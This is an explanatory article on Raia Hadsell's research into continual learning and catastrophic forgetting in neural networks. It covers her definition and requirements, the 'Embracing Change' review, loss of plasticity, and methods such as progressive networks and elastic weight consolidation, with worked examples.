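# Raia Hadsell on continual learning: the argument, the 2020 review "Embracing Change" and the methods

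## What continual learning is and why Hadsell took it up

Continual learning is the ability of a machine-learning system to learn one skill after another, from data that change over time, while keeping earlier ones. People do this all their lives, but artificial neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new ones. Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, has argued since 2016 that this weakness is an obstacle to human-level intelligence in machines.

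Hadsell came to continual learning from robotics. Her doctoral thesis at New York University was on long-range vision for off-road robots. She joined DeepMind in early 2014, when, according to her homepage, it was a 50-person startup that Google had just bought. In September 2026 she was co-leading DeepMind's Frontier AI unit, according to MIT Technology Review's speaker biography *Raia Hadsell*. The unit had roughly a thousand researchers and engineers, according to Air Street Press' *The case for intelligence beyond language* (2026).

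After visiting Hadsell's lab, the science writer Tom Chivers pointed out in UnHerd that an engineer can show an image classifier billions of pictures from the internet, but can't have a robot pick up a cup billions of times, because that would take centuries. A robot that had to relearn its old skills every time it learned a new one would have to keep repeating that slow practice.

### The agent that forgot Pong

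A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. Training adjusts these weights. The network receives an example, such as a picture of a cat, and produces an answer. The training program compares the answer with the right one to measure the error, then calculates the gradient, which describes how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error and moves on to the next example. After many of these adjustments, the weights reach values that work well. For an agent that plays a game, the score takes the place of the right answer.

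Hadsell's favourite illustration uses two old video games. She would train an agent on Pong, a simple table-tennis game, until it won every match 20 to nil. Then she would train the same agent on Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a bouncing ball. When the agent played Pong again, it lost every match 20 to nil. The training on Breakout had moved the weights away from the values the agent needed to play Pong, and nothing in the procedure had prevented this.

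Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and have known about it for more than three decades. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces the history. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors expected the damage to be mild, because the many small changes a new task makes might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. Experiments published in 1989 and 1990 showed instead that simple networks lost their earlier learning drastically after only a little training on something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who ran the first of these experiments, chose the word "catastrophic" because people forget so much less. Work in 2013 found the same failure in modern deep networks.

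Van de Ven and colleagues explain that the same network can learn both tasks if the training mixes examples of both from the start. The problem therefore comes from the order of the data, not from the network being too small for two games.

### Hadsell's definition

Hadsell defines continual learning most fully in *Continual Learning in Complex Environments*, a set of lecture slides she made as DeepMind's director of robotics. In her definition, the learning environment is non-stationary, meaning that the distribution of data or tasks changes over time, and the system has to complete a set of tasks in sequence. One task may give way to the next abruptly or smoothly, and tasks may be long or short and may come back. The learning may be supervised (with right answers supplied), unsupervised (without them) or by reinforcement (with rewards). Her definition also allows for settings without well-defined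 tasks.

Van de Ven and colleagues also include in their definition that learning must be incremental, so that new knowledge adds to the old and does not overwrite it. Hadsell differs slightly, treating this as a requirement on a solution. By her definition, the Pong agent faced a continual learning problem and failed at it, whereas by theirs it did not learn continually at all.

They also supply a notation. Each training example comes from task *t* with probability π<sub>t</sub>, which can change from one example to the next. The schedule is the list of these probabilities over time. For Hadsell's agent, the probability of Pong is 1 throughout the first phase and 0 throughout the second. It is also continual learning if the probability of Pong falls gradually from 1 to 0 while that of Breakout rises, even though there is no single moment when the task switches.

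The schedule makes it easier to distinguish continual learning from three related approaches. In multitask learning, the schedule stays the same throughout training, with half the examples from Pong and half from Breakout, shuffled together. Statisticians call data like this, drawn independently from one fixed distribution, i.i.d. The network has no occasion to forget either game because it keeps training on both, but all the tasks must be available before training starts.

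A continual learner has to take tasks as they come. Curriculum learning also presents tasks in sequence, but the learner, or what Hadsell calls "a beneficent teacher", controls that sequence and can start with easy material or go back to a skill that is slipping.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on new data, and it usually counts as a success if the network does well on that data. The Breakout phase of Hadsell's example was fine-tuning, and it went perfectly by that standard. Continual learning can consist of many such steps, but the network must also maintain its old scores.

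### Six requirements and their conflicts

What would a good solution look like? Hadsell lists six requirements:

1. Little access to earlier tasks. The system has no unlimited store of past experience and cannot go back and practise.
2. Little growth. The model and its computation may not swell with each task, which rules out adding a new model every time.
3. Fast adaptation and recovery. The system adjusts quickly to new tasks or changed conditions, and quickly regains its form when an old task returns.
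4. Little forgetting. Training on new tasks does not significantly reduce performance on earlier ones.
5. Lasting plasticity. The system goes on learning effectively however many tasks it has already seen.
6. Transfer in both directions. Learning one task improves related ones, later tasks (forward transfer) as well as earlier tasks (backward transfer).

Van de Ven and colleagues illustrate transfer between tasks with the example of someone who plays the piano and usually finds the violin easier to learn as a result. Backward transfer, in which learning the violin would also improve the person's piano playing, has been especially hard to achieve in neural networks.

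Most of these six requirements are easy to meet individually, but meeting them all together is difficult, and Hadsell says that some of them compete. A system with a separate network for each game forgets nothing, as long as it knows which game it is playing, but it needs another network for every new game, and learning Pong doesn't help it learn Breakout. Storing every example and retraining on all of them violates the first requirement. A network frozen after learning Pong keeps its skill at Pong but can never learn Breakout.

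The sharpest conflict is between limiting a model's growth and limiting its forgetting. A model of fixed capacity, she writes, cannot maintain perfect recall over an arbitrarily long sequence of tasks. For example, a network with a million weights of 32 bits each can store at most 32 million bits. Suppose each new game requires 100,000 bits of information that no earlier game supplied. After 320 games the network is full, and learning another means overwriting something. Related games share information, so a real network might last much longer, but if every task adds some fixed minimum of new information, the network will eventually fill up no matter how it is trained.

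Reducing forgetting also reduces plasticity, the ability to learn new things, well before the network is full. Many remedies partly freeze the connections that matter most to an old task. According to UnHerd's account of Hadsell's work, the agent has fewer free connections after each task, so it becomes more skilful but less able to learn. This is called the stability-plasticity dilemma. Hadsell speculated to Chivers that infants are at the other extreme, and that people remember nothing of their first years because in a young brain "everything is connected and nothing is protected". The phrase is also a fair description of a network with no safeguards against forgetting.

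Transfer can also conflict with perfect recall. For learning Pong to help a network play Breakout, the two games must share weights, and changing a shared weight for one game alters play in the other, for better or worse. A system that prevents all such alterations avoids forgetting but also rules out backward transfer, in which learning a new task improves performance on an earlier one.

Hadsell eases the conflict between the requirements through the third, fast recovery, which permits some forgetting. If an agent can return to its old level at Pong after a handful of games, the earlier decline in its play does little harm. Beyond that, she offers no general rule for how much a model should remember or how far it may grow, and remarks that real applications determine the answer. The organisers of a 2018 NeurIPS workshop on continual learning, among them her collaborator Razvan Pascanu, also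 left the question open. They wrote in the workshop's announcement that the requirements "seem to be in opposition" and asked researchers what the right trade-offs were.

So continual learning comes in degrees. Since people forget too, the claim about human-level intelligence only makes sense if it means that a machine needs a balance of memory and flexibility somewhere near the human one. Hadsell's list does not specify that balance. Van de Ven and colleagues summarise another list, from 2022, which adds tolerance of noisy, uncleaned data and the ability to work without being told which task is at hand.

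### Two hard cases

Companies commonly retrain a model from scratch every few months on all their data, old and new. Van de Ven and colleagues report that training only on the new data does not work, and that even continuing to train the existing model on old and new data together often gives disappointing results, so engineers start again despite the cost. From the outside, the product behaves as a continual learner should, gaining knowledge each year and losing little.

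Retraining on all the collected data still fails Hadsell's requirements, because it needs full access to the old data, its computation grows with the dataset, and the model doesn't adapt between retrainings. It also falls outside one branch of the definition in *Continual Learning for Robotics* (Lesort, Lomonaco and colleagues, 2019), which covers settings where the training data are never all available at once. Here they are, because the company has collected and shuffled data from a changing world into a fixed dataset. The boundary isn't sharp, though. An engineer who mixes a small sample of old examples into training on new ones is using replay, which Hadsell counts as a continual learning method. The difference is how much old data the method has to keep.

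The other case is a model whose weights never change but which saves notes on information it has found. A program later adds the relevant notes to the model's input when they might help. Using information in the input without changing the weights is called in-context learning. Does such a system learn continually?

Hadsell's definition doesn't mention weights, and the note-keeper meets several of her requirements well. One note may be enough for it to adapt, new notes need not erase old ones, and its frozen network can't lose plasticity through further training because it isn't trained further. Her slides include systems that consult stored experience when they act among the memory-based solutions. But the notes pile up, and her requirements don't allow unlimited storage. Transfer is also limited by how well the frozen network can use what it reads, so a note about the angle of the ball in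 Pong is of little use to a network that lacks the skill to act on it in time.

The most consistent view is that a network and its notes can together be a continual learner, though the network itself is not. Hadsell's slides are about training networks, and the conflicts she describes arise in that training. Whether a system that keeps notes could be enough for general intelligence is a separate question, debated much more now than when she drew up her list.

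### The claim in her talks, 2016 to 2019

Hadsell made the claim about human-level intelligence in almost its final form in 2016, when she and her colleagues published a paper on progressive networks, a design that adds a new block of network for each task. According to the summary on her homepage, learning sequences of tasks, with transfer and without catastrophic forgetting, "remains a key obstacle to achieving human-level intelligence". She used the same sentence to announce a talk at Imperial College London. Also in 2016, she gave an invited talk at a workshop called "Continual Learning and Deep Networks" (NeurIPS, *Invited talk*, 2016). The organisers wanted that first meeting to draw up a complete list of what a continual learner should be able to do.

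On 13 March 2017 DeepMind announced elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects the weights an old task depends on. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), including Hadsell, called it "an important step towards more intelligent programs" in *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks*. The wording is more careful than the previous year's and does not mention human-level intelligence.

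In later talks, Hadsell tied forgetting to the direction of the field. She spoke in Lausanne on 30 January 2018 under the title *Deep reinforcement learning in complex environments*, and gave a seminar with the same title at Oxford. In the Oxford abstract, she explained that forgetting was becoming more relevant as researchers moved "towards AGI systems that learn online, from sequential experience". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. The reasoning is that a system can avoid forgetting if it trains once on a fixed dataset, but not if it learns as it goes. She returned to the NeurIPS workshop as an invited speaker in Montreal on 7 December 2018.

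Hadsell gave a talk on 15 July 2019 for a society of researchers in evolutionary computation. Its description on SlidesLive (2019) includes the more concrete criticism that agents could beat any human at a single task but often could not carry that performance over to further tasks, "especially if experienced sequentially". This generalizes the Pong example, and it is the part of her case that anyone could check at the time.

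Hadsell's strongest wording is in the slides, which cite papers from 2020. She writes that continual learning "is considered to be requisite to achieve human-level intelligence". That is a stronger claim than calling something an obstacle, which engineers might find a way around. She cites a 2017 article on neuroscience and AI by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis and others, and gives no argument of her own on the slide. Human-level intelligence is one of four gains she lists. The others are applications that keep up with a changing problem, such as models of an epidemic; robots that add skills over time; and far more efficient training, even on data that never change. Those three would be worth having even if general intelligence did not require continual learning.

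## The argument of "Embracing Change"

*Embracing Change*, a review that Hadsell, Rao and colleagues (2020) published in Trends in Cognitive Sciences, presents more efficient training as the main potential benefit of continual learning. In the abstract, they observe that AI research has mostly relied on fixed datasets, whereas animals learn from a continuous stream of experience. They attribute neural networks' difficulty with such streams to the way training changes the weights, and write that continual learning could "radically improve deep learning". Hadsell sets out the argument step by step in her lecture slides.

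### A tug-of-war over every weight

In the slides, Hadsell describes training as a tug-of-war. Each example produces a gradient that pulls each weight towards a larger or smaller value. The training program adds up the pulls from a small batch of examples and moves the weight in the net direction. When the data are shuffled, every task contributes pulls, and the weight settles where they cancel. If one task is missing from the data, nothing opposes the pulls from the others, and the network forgets the missing task.

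A network with a single weight, *w*, is enough to show this. Suppose task A has error 2(*w* − 1)², which is zero at *w* = 1, and task B has error ½(*w* + 1)², which is zero at *w* = −1. The gradients are 4(*w* − 1) and *w* + 1, and training moves *w* in the opposite direction to the gradient. When the network trains on both tasks together, *w* settles where the gradients add up to zero, at *w* = 0.6. The gradients there are −1.6 for A and 1.6 for B, so A pulls *w* up as hard as B pulls it down. The errors are 0.32 on A and 1.28 on B, which is the lowest possible total.

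Suppose the model trains on A alone and then on B alone. The first phase takes *w* to 1 and A's error to 0. In the second phase, if each step moves *w* by a tenth of B's gradient, *w* goes from 1 to 0.8, then 0.62, then 0.46. It passes the compromise on the third step and continues to −1, where A's error is 8. A's gradient there would be four times as large as B's was at the start of the phase, but it has no effect because training no longer includes examples of A.

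Forgetting can happen even when one setting of the weights would solve both tasks, which wasn't possible with a single weight. Suppose there are two weights, *u* and *v*, and A's error is (*u* + *v* − 2)² while B's is *u*². Setting *u* to 0 and *v* to 2 solves both tasks. If both weights start at 0, training on A moves each to 1, because the gradient is the same for both. Training on B then returns *u* to 0 and leaves *v* at 1, so A's error rises from 0 to 1.

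Hadsell's conclusion that data must be i.i.d. for learning to converge is slightly too strong. Strict alternation between A and B isn't random sampling, yet it keeps *w* close to 0.6 if the steps are small. Engineers who train on very large datasets often read them in one fixed shuffled order because fresh random sampling takes too many resources, as Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023) note in *Continual Learning*. The important condition, which Hadsell also gives, is that every task keeps turning up.

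### Would it make training cheaper?

Hadsell's bolder claim is that continual learning could bring "unprecedented learning efficiency" even when the data never change. She introduces it by pointing out that nobody would study biology by opening the textbook at random pages. A network learns most examples in a dataset quickly and then needs many repetitions for the rest. It has to keep training on the easy examples so that it doesn't forget them, and most of that computation is wasted. She adds that networks tend to discover concepts one at a time even when the data contain all of them from the start. If learning is sequential anyway, a method that could do it without forgetting would avoid the wasted computation.

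For the first point she cites two papers from 2017, one on memorisation in deep networks and one on giving more weight to uncertain examples. For the second, her sources include *Ray Interference* (2019), a DeepMind paper by Schaul, Borsa, Pascanu and colleagues. They studied a very small problem in which an agent sees one of two signals and earns a reward for choosing the matching action. The agent's choices under the two signals share one weight, so the tasks interfere with each other.

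Suppose the agent chooses correctly 10% of the time on the first signal and 50% on the second. By their equations, its score on the second signal rises at a rate of 0.10, while its score on the first falls slightly, at a rate of 0.006. The agent starts improving on the first signal only when it has nearly mastered the second, and then only slowly, because an agent that rarely chooses correctly rarely gets a reward to learn from. With eight signals, the learning curve looks like a staircase, and each flat stretch lasts exponentially longer than the one before.

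This is weak support for a claim about fixed data. When Schaul and colleagues supplied the right answers in place of rewards, the two tasks still interfered with each other as much as before, but the flat stretches disappeared. In the same example, both scores rise, at rates of 0.12 and 0.025. The stalling occurs only when an agent's own poor choices limit what it can learn from, which cannot happen with a fixed, labelled dataset.

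"Embracing Change" cites earlier work on simplified "deep linear" networks, which learn patterns one after another even from fixed data, but leaves open whether those patterns interfere with one another. The review also raises a question that is awkward for Hadsell's argument. If training on all tasks at once amounts to learning them in sequence, why does it work so much better than real sequential training? Hadsell and her co-authors profess their "ignorance", but one of their guesses is that the tug-of-war itself helps by acting as a rehearsal of old tasks.

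Later work supports the claim that the tug-of-war holds back training even on fixed data. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 14 million to 472 million weights on ordinary shuffled text. Early in training, improvement slowed abruptly. The researchers measured how far gains on some words were cancelled by losses on others, on a scale from 0 (no cancelling) to 1 (complete cancelling). During the slowdown this figure rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which cut overall improvement tenfold. Smaller changes on individual words cut it by a factor of only 1.5. Mircea and colleagues suggest that the tug-of-war might be reduced directly, but they tested no way of doing so.

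In *Progressive Data Dropout*, Shriram M S, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested a training program that leaves out what the network already knows. After each pass through a set of images, the program stopped training on any image whose correct label the network gave a probability of at least 30%. The last pass used every image again, as revision. On ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, a common network called ResNet-50 reached 75.0% accuracy after 100 passes of normal training, and 76.2% after the equivalent of 33 passes with skipping. A smaller network, MobileNet-V2, lost three percentage points, but most of the networks they tried lost little or nothing.

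That is good evidence that much repetition is wasteful, but not that avoiding the waste requires continual learning, since the method protects old knowledge only through the final revision. Dropping images at random did even better in most tests, with 79.2% for ResNet-50. The random version was supposed to follow the same schedule, but its reported run used 46 passes' worth of updates instead of 33, so the results aren't perfectly comparable. Still, the benefit doesn't seem to come mainly from knowing which images the network has learned. The experiments also covered only images, and the savings shrank on larger datasets.

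Verwimp and colleagues, again including Pascanu, repeated the efficiency claim in 2023 and cited the review for it, but they had no experiment on fixed data. Their survey of 77 recent papers on continual learning suggests one reason. The field had concentrated on saving memory, so more than half the papers never mentioned how much computation their methods used. The best saving they report is from a group that cut training time by a factor of ten, at similar accuracy, when adding new data to a trained model without starting again. That is a different problem from training on fixed data, for which Hadsell's claim is still a conjecture.

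### Networks that stop learning

The slides also contain a warning that has held up much better. Neural networks learn well partly because engineers choose their starting weights carefully. In a system that learns for life, only the first task starts from those weights, and each later task starts from whatever weights the previous one left. Hadsell cites early signs that this pushes a network towards memorising examples instead of learning general patterns. In an extreme case, she writes, the problem becomes an "inability to learn" rather than forgetting.

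Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in Nature. They turned ImageNet into a long series of small tasks, each to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats from houses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 pictures and tested it on 200 new ones. They didn't test it on old tasks, so forgetting could not lower the score. On early tasks the network got up to 88% right. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear network, which has no intermediate layers, and at some training speeds it did worse.

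In another experiment, the researchers added image classes five at a time, up to 100, and kept all the old images in the training data. By the end, the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on the same images. The common practice of retraining from scratch avoids this loss of accuracy, though it looks wasteful.

The worst result came from a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk. With floor friction held constant, a standard reinforcement learning method improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed every time. Although the task stayed the same, the data changed as the robot's behaviour changed.

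Many units in the failing networks had become dormant, meaning they hardly ever responded to any input. Dohare and colleagues therefore devised continual backpropagation, which adds gradual replacement of units to ordinary training. It rates each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps. Occasionally it gives the lowest-rated unit new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing ones to zero, so that the reset doesn't disturb what the network already does. In the experiment with 100 classes, it replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared. A simpler and much older method, a penalty on large weights, also preserved plasticity over 5,000 of the two-object tasks.

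Part of the severity comes from the tests themselves, most of which switch abruptly between unrelated tasks. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) tested gradual changes instead. They gave random labels to pictures of handwritten digits and reshuffled the labels for each new task. With abrupt switches, a small network fell from perfect accuracy on its training pictures to guessing within 50 tasks. When the labels changed in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. They argue that a small change moves the best weights only slightly, so ordinary training can follow. One of their ways of smoothing a transition is to mix examples from the old task into the new one, but this needs access to old data, which Hadsell's requirements restrict.

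In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested whether findings from small networks and artificial tasks apply to modern language models. They trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights (excluding those that encode the vocabulary), on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens, or word fragments, of each at a time. After every full cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how fast it learned. Training on the other languages helped at first, but eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly than it had before. The slowdown began after one cycle in the smallest model and after seven in an 83-million-weight model.

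The onset roughly follows the formula *T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269, where *P* is the number of weights and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning starts to slow. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts slowing after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights, and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. This agrees with work from 2025 that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite, in which billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, while 7-billion-weight models showed no consistent damage at 2 trillion.

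The same decline appeared in three small models trained on all eight languages shuffled together, so changing tasks are not its only cause. But the effect was small, at most a few per cent at its onset in the larger models' learning curves, and these results don't show that today's far larger models suffer noticeably from it.

No one has found a single cause of the loss of plasticity. Dormant units, oversized weights and attention that is too diffuse or too concentrated all appeared in these language models, but none of them tracked the decline in every model. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points to the effective learning rate, which is roughly the size of each training step relative to the weights. Keeping this rate from falling too far reduced the loss of plasticity, and raising it again restored some of the network's early ability to learn new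 features.

### Four families of solutions

In the slides, Hadsell presents continual learning methods as ways to stabilize the tug-of-war between tasks when the old tasks no longer supply gradients. She sorts the methods into four families and says that most are inspired by biology. Princeton neuroscientists Pisupati and Niv (2022) explain the biological parallels in *The challenges of lifelong learning in biological and artificial systems*.

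**Gradient-based methods** change the pulls on the weights. Some alter a new gradient that conflicts with old tasks. Others use distillation, which trains the network to keep reproducing its earlier outputs. Still others, such as elastic weight consolidation, tie important weights to their old values. In the one-weight example, adding a penalty of 2(*w* − 1)² while training on B exactly replaces A's missing pull, and *w* settles at 0.6 without any examples of A. The main weakness is that it is hard to know which of a real network's millions of weights to protect, and how strongly. In the example, a penalty 25 times as large would stop *w* at 0.98, and the network would learn almost nothing about B.

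The biological counterpart to holding weights in place is a set of rules by which synapses, the connections between neurons, protect earlier learning. Animals can also protect it too much. Pisupati and Niv give the example of fears that return long after the threat has gone because the original association survived intact. However, *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) reviews evidence that neurons gradually change their responses even while an animal's behaviour stays the same, which fits poorly with methods that hold weights in place.

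**Modular methods** give tasks separate parts of a network, much as brains form new structures or representations when circumstances change drastically. If A and B each had their own weight, both errors would be zero. Progressive networks add blocks for new tasks, while PathNet, another DeepMind design, starts with a large network and sends new tasks through unused parts. The network must therefore either grow or start large, and methods that add blocks also require information about when one task ends and the next begins. Progress and Compress limits the growth by transferring new learning into a network of fixed size.

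**Memory-based methods** use examples of old tasks to keep a model from forgetting them. The simplest is replay, which stores past examples for reuse and resembles the brain's reactivation of past experiences. Hadsell calls it "simple but effective", but the store grows as tasks accumulate. A generative model avoids this by producing imitations of old examples. CURL (continual unsupervised representation learning), which Rao, Hadsell and others introduced in 2019, works this way on unlabelled images. It sorts images into clusters and adds a new cluster when enough images fit none of the existing ones. During training, it mixes new data with images that a saved copy of the model generates from the old clusters. CURL doesn't need a signal that the task has changed, but what it remembers can be no better than the images it generates.

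Storage may be a smaller problem than the field has assumed. Verwimp and colleagues cite an estimate that storing a standard version of ImageNet costs 66 cents a month, while training one model on it costs $500, enough to store it for 63 years. Privacy rules or a small device can still prevent storing old data. Replay has a more basic drawback for Hadsell's efficiency claim: it prevents forgetting by continuing to train on old tasks alongside new ones, so it keeps some of the repetition that continual learning was supposed to remove.

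**Meta-learning** uses training, rather than hand design, to find a solution. An inner loop learns individual tasks, and an outer loop adjusts how the inner loop learns so that it does better across many tasks. Pisupati and Niv compare the outer loop to evolution. In Warped Gradient Descent, which Sebastian Flennerhag, Hadsell and others published in 2020, extra "warp" layers sit between a network's ordinary layers. The warp layers stay fixed while the network learns a task, but they reshape the gradients that reach the ordinary layers. The outer loop then adjusts the warp layers. If it also scores the network on earlier tasks, it trains the warp layers to steer updates away from directions that cause forgetting. Hadsell warns that there is "no free lunch" here, because the method takes a lot of computation and someone has to choose the training tasks carefully, since a network trained on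 one kind of change may cope badly with another.

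## The methods from Hadsell's group

Between 2016 and 2018, Hadsell's group published three methods for reducing forgetting. Progressive networks forget nothing but grow with every task. Elastic weight consolidation keeps the network at one size but allows some forgetting. Progress and Compress combines the two.

### Progressive networks

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, gave each task its own network, called a column. Once the first column has learned Pong, the training program freezes its weights and adds a second column, with random starting weights, for the next game. Each layer of the new column takes input from the layer below it and also from the matching layer of the old column. The links between columns are called lateral connections, and their weights are trained along with the new column. Layer *i* of column *k* computes

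*h*<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup> = *f*( *W*<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup> *h*<sub>i−1</sub><sup>(k)</sup> + Σ<sub>j<k</sub> *U*<sub>i</sub><sup>(k:j)</sup> *h*<sub>i−1</sub><sup>(j)</sup> )

where *h* is a layer's output, *W* holds the weights inside the column, *U* holds the lateral weights, and *f* replaces negative values with zero.

The lateral connections run only from old columns to new ones, so training on Breakout cannot affect the Pong column, and the agent plays Pong exactly as well as before. If the Pong column already detects a moving ball, the Breakout column can use that signal. If the signal doesn't help, training can shrink the lateral weights towards zero.

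The researchers tested the method on altered versions of Pong (noisy, recoloured, zoomed or flipped), on other Atari games and on 3D mazes. They measured the average score over all of training, as a percentage of the score of a network trained from scratch on the target game. They mainly compared the method with fine-tuning all the weights of a network that had already learned the first game.

| | Two columns, mean | Fine-tuning, mean | Two columns, median | Fine-tuning, median |
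|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong variants | 209 | 181 | 169 | 160 |
| Atari games | 132 | 133 | 112 | 110 |
| 3D mazes | 491 | 235 | 115 | 112 |

The medians are nearly equal, so on a typical game progressive networks learned about as fast as fine-tuned ones. A few hard mazes account for the big difference in the maze averages. All these figures average the best 3 of 25 runs with different settings, so they reflect well-tuned performance. As a control, the researchers also froze a first column that had learned nothing. The resulting network still scored 134 on the Pong variants and 185 on the mazes, so some of the gain over training from scratch did not come from earlier learning.

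The main advantage of progressive networks over fine-tuning is that the agent can still play the old game. Transfer also improved slightly as columns were added, reaching a mean of 141 on Atari with four columns. It was worst when a new column relied entirely on the old columns' visual features. Rusu and colleagues suggest that the agent may have got stuck at mediocre play because the old features were good enough for it.

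One drawback is that the number of weights rises with the square of the number of tasks, because each new column needs connections to all the earlier ones. Ten columns have 45 pairs to connect, and 50 columns have 1,225. Rusu and colleagues found that later columns used less and less of their capacity, and proposed pruning them in future work. The agent also has to be told which game it is playing to use the right column. Because old columns never change, there is no backward transfer.

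### Elastic weight consolidation

In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues used a single network and made its important weights harder to change. They took the idea from experiments on mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the tiny spines that carry its synapses grow and stay enlarged while it learns other things. If researchers erase those spines, the mouse loses the skill.

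The method relies on large networks having many settings of their weights that do a task equally well. A good setting for task B probably exists close to the one that training found for task A. To decide which weights can safely move, Kirkpatrick and colleagues start from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence changes probabilities. Let θ stand for all the weights, and *D*<sub>A</sub> and *D*<sub>B</sub> for the two tasks' data. Then

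log *p*(θ | *D*<sub>A</sub>, *D*<sub>B</sub>) = log *p*(*D*<sub>B</sub> | θ) + log *p*(θ | *D*<sub>A</sub>) − log *p*(*D*<sub>B</sub> | *D*<sub>A</sub>)

The left side is the quantity to maximise when training on both tasks together. On the right, the first term is B's error with a minus sign, −*L*<sub>B</sub>(θ). The last term doesn't depend on the weights, so it can be ignored. The middle term contains all the information about A that the network needs to keep. If the program could store that term, it could throw away A's data.

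The exact term is far too complicated to store, so the method approximates it. Training on A ends at weights θ<sup>∗</sup><sub>A</sub>, where the middle term is at a peak. At a peak the slope is zero, and close to it the curve looks like an upside-down parabola. How sharply it bends for weight *i* depends on the second derivative of A's error, which the Fisher information *F*<sub>i</sub> estimates. *F*<sub>i</sub> is cheap to calculate because it needs only first derivatives, which training already uses. Putting in the parabola and reversing the signs gives the quantity to minimise:

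*L*(θ) = *L*<sub>B</sub>(θ) + Σ<sub>i</sub> (λ/2) *F*<sub>i</sub> (θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sup>∗</sup><sub>A,i</sub>)²

The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A. The number λ sets how much the old task counts. In a strict derivation, λ would be the number of training examples for task A, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose it by trial.

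In the one-weight example, the second derivative of A's error is 4. With *F* = 4 and λ = 1, the formula gives a penalty of 2(*w* − 1)². This equals A's error, so *w* again settles at the compromise of 0.6.

The match is perfect only because the errors are exactly quadratic. A parabola describes a real network's error well only near θ<sup>∗</sup><sub>A</sub>. The formula also treats each weight separately, though the effect of changing one weight can depend on the others. In the earlier two-weight example, A's error is (*u* + *v* − 2)², B's is *u*², and training on A ends with both weights at 1. Elastic weight consolidation with λ = 1 then settles at *u* = 0.5 and *v* = 1, with an error of 0.25 on each task. This is better than plain training, which leaves an error of 1 on A, but *u* = 0 and *v* = 2 would give zero error on both tasks. The method misses that solution because its penalty doesn't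 account for how a rise in *v* can offset a fall in *u*. Recording how every pair of weights interacts would solve this, but a million weights would require a table of a trillion numbers.

#### Digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. Each new task scrambled the pixels of every picture in a new fixed pattern, so the network had to relearn the digits. With ordinary training, it quickly forgot the earlier patterns. Holding every weight equally close to its old value reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the next pattern. When the more important weights were held more firmly, the network learned a long series of patterns with only a modest rise in errors. For very different patterns, it used largely separate weights in its early layers but shared those near the output, because the answers were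 always the same ten digits.

The Atari test was harder. In each experiment, an agent learned ten games in random order, returning to some of them several times. Scores for each game ran from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. Without the penalty, the total never reached 1 because the agent could play only one game at a time. With the penalty, the agent learned to play several games but still scored less than ten separate networks would have.

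The result came from the whole system, not the penalty alone. The agent also had a separate store of recent play for each game, a few adjustable numbers in each layer that were specific to each game, and a program that recognised which game was on the screen. The program worked well, since telling the agent the true game improved its score only modestly.

To find out why the agent fell short, the researchers trained one on a single game, Breakout, and added random noise to its weights. Noise did less damage when it was concentrated on weights with low Fisher information, so this measure does identify important weights. They then changed only what was completely irrelevant by this measure. This should have had no effect, but it hurt the agent's play as much as the noise concentrated on low-importance weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that the method underestimates how much some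 weights matter, and said this was probably its main limitation.

#### Telling apart classes learned at different times

Neither experiment tested a situation that is especially hard for weight protection. Suppose a network learns to distinguish 0s from 1s, then 2s from 3s, and must then identify any of the four digits. Van de Ven and colleagues call this class-incremental learning, in contrast to task-incremental learning, where the network is always told which pair a digit belongs to. The network never sees a 0 and a 2 in the same phase, so it never has to learn to tell them apart. During the second phase, it can also reduce its error by labelling every image a 2 or a 3. Weight protection only preserves what the network has already learned, so it can't supply the missing distinction. Replay can, because it includes old and new digits in the same training.

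Sometimes old classes recur in the training data without a replay method. Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained networks without any protection against forgetting on long sequences of tasks. Each task contained only a few classes, which recurred in new combinations in later tasks. On handwritten digits, accuracy over all ten classes hardly improved during the first few tasks. Over a much longer sequence, most versions of the training reached the accuracy of a network trained on shuffled data. The most reliable version left absent classes out of each update, so that learning 2s and 3s didn't make the network less likely to answer "0" or "1".

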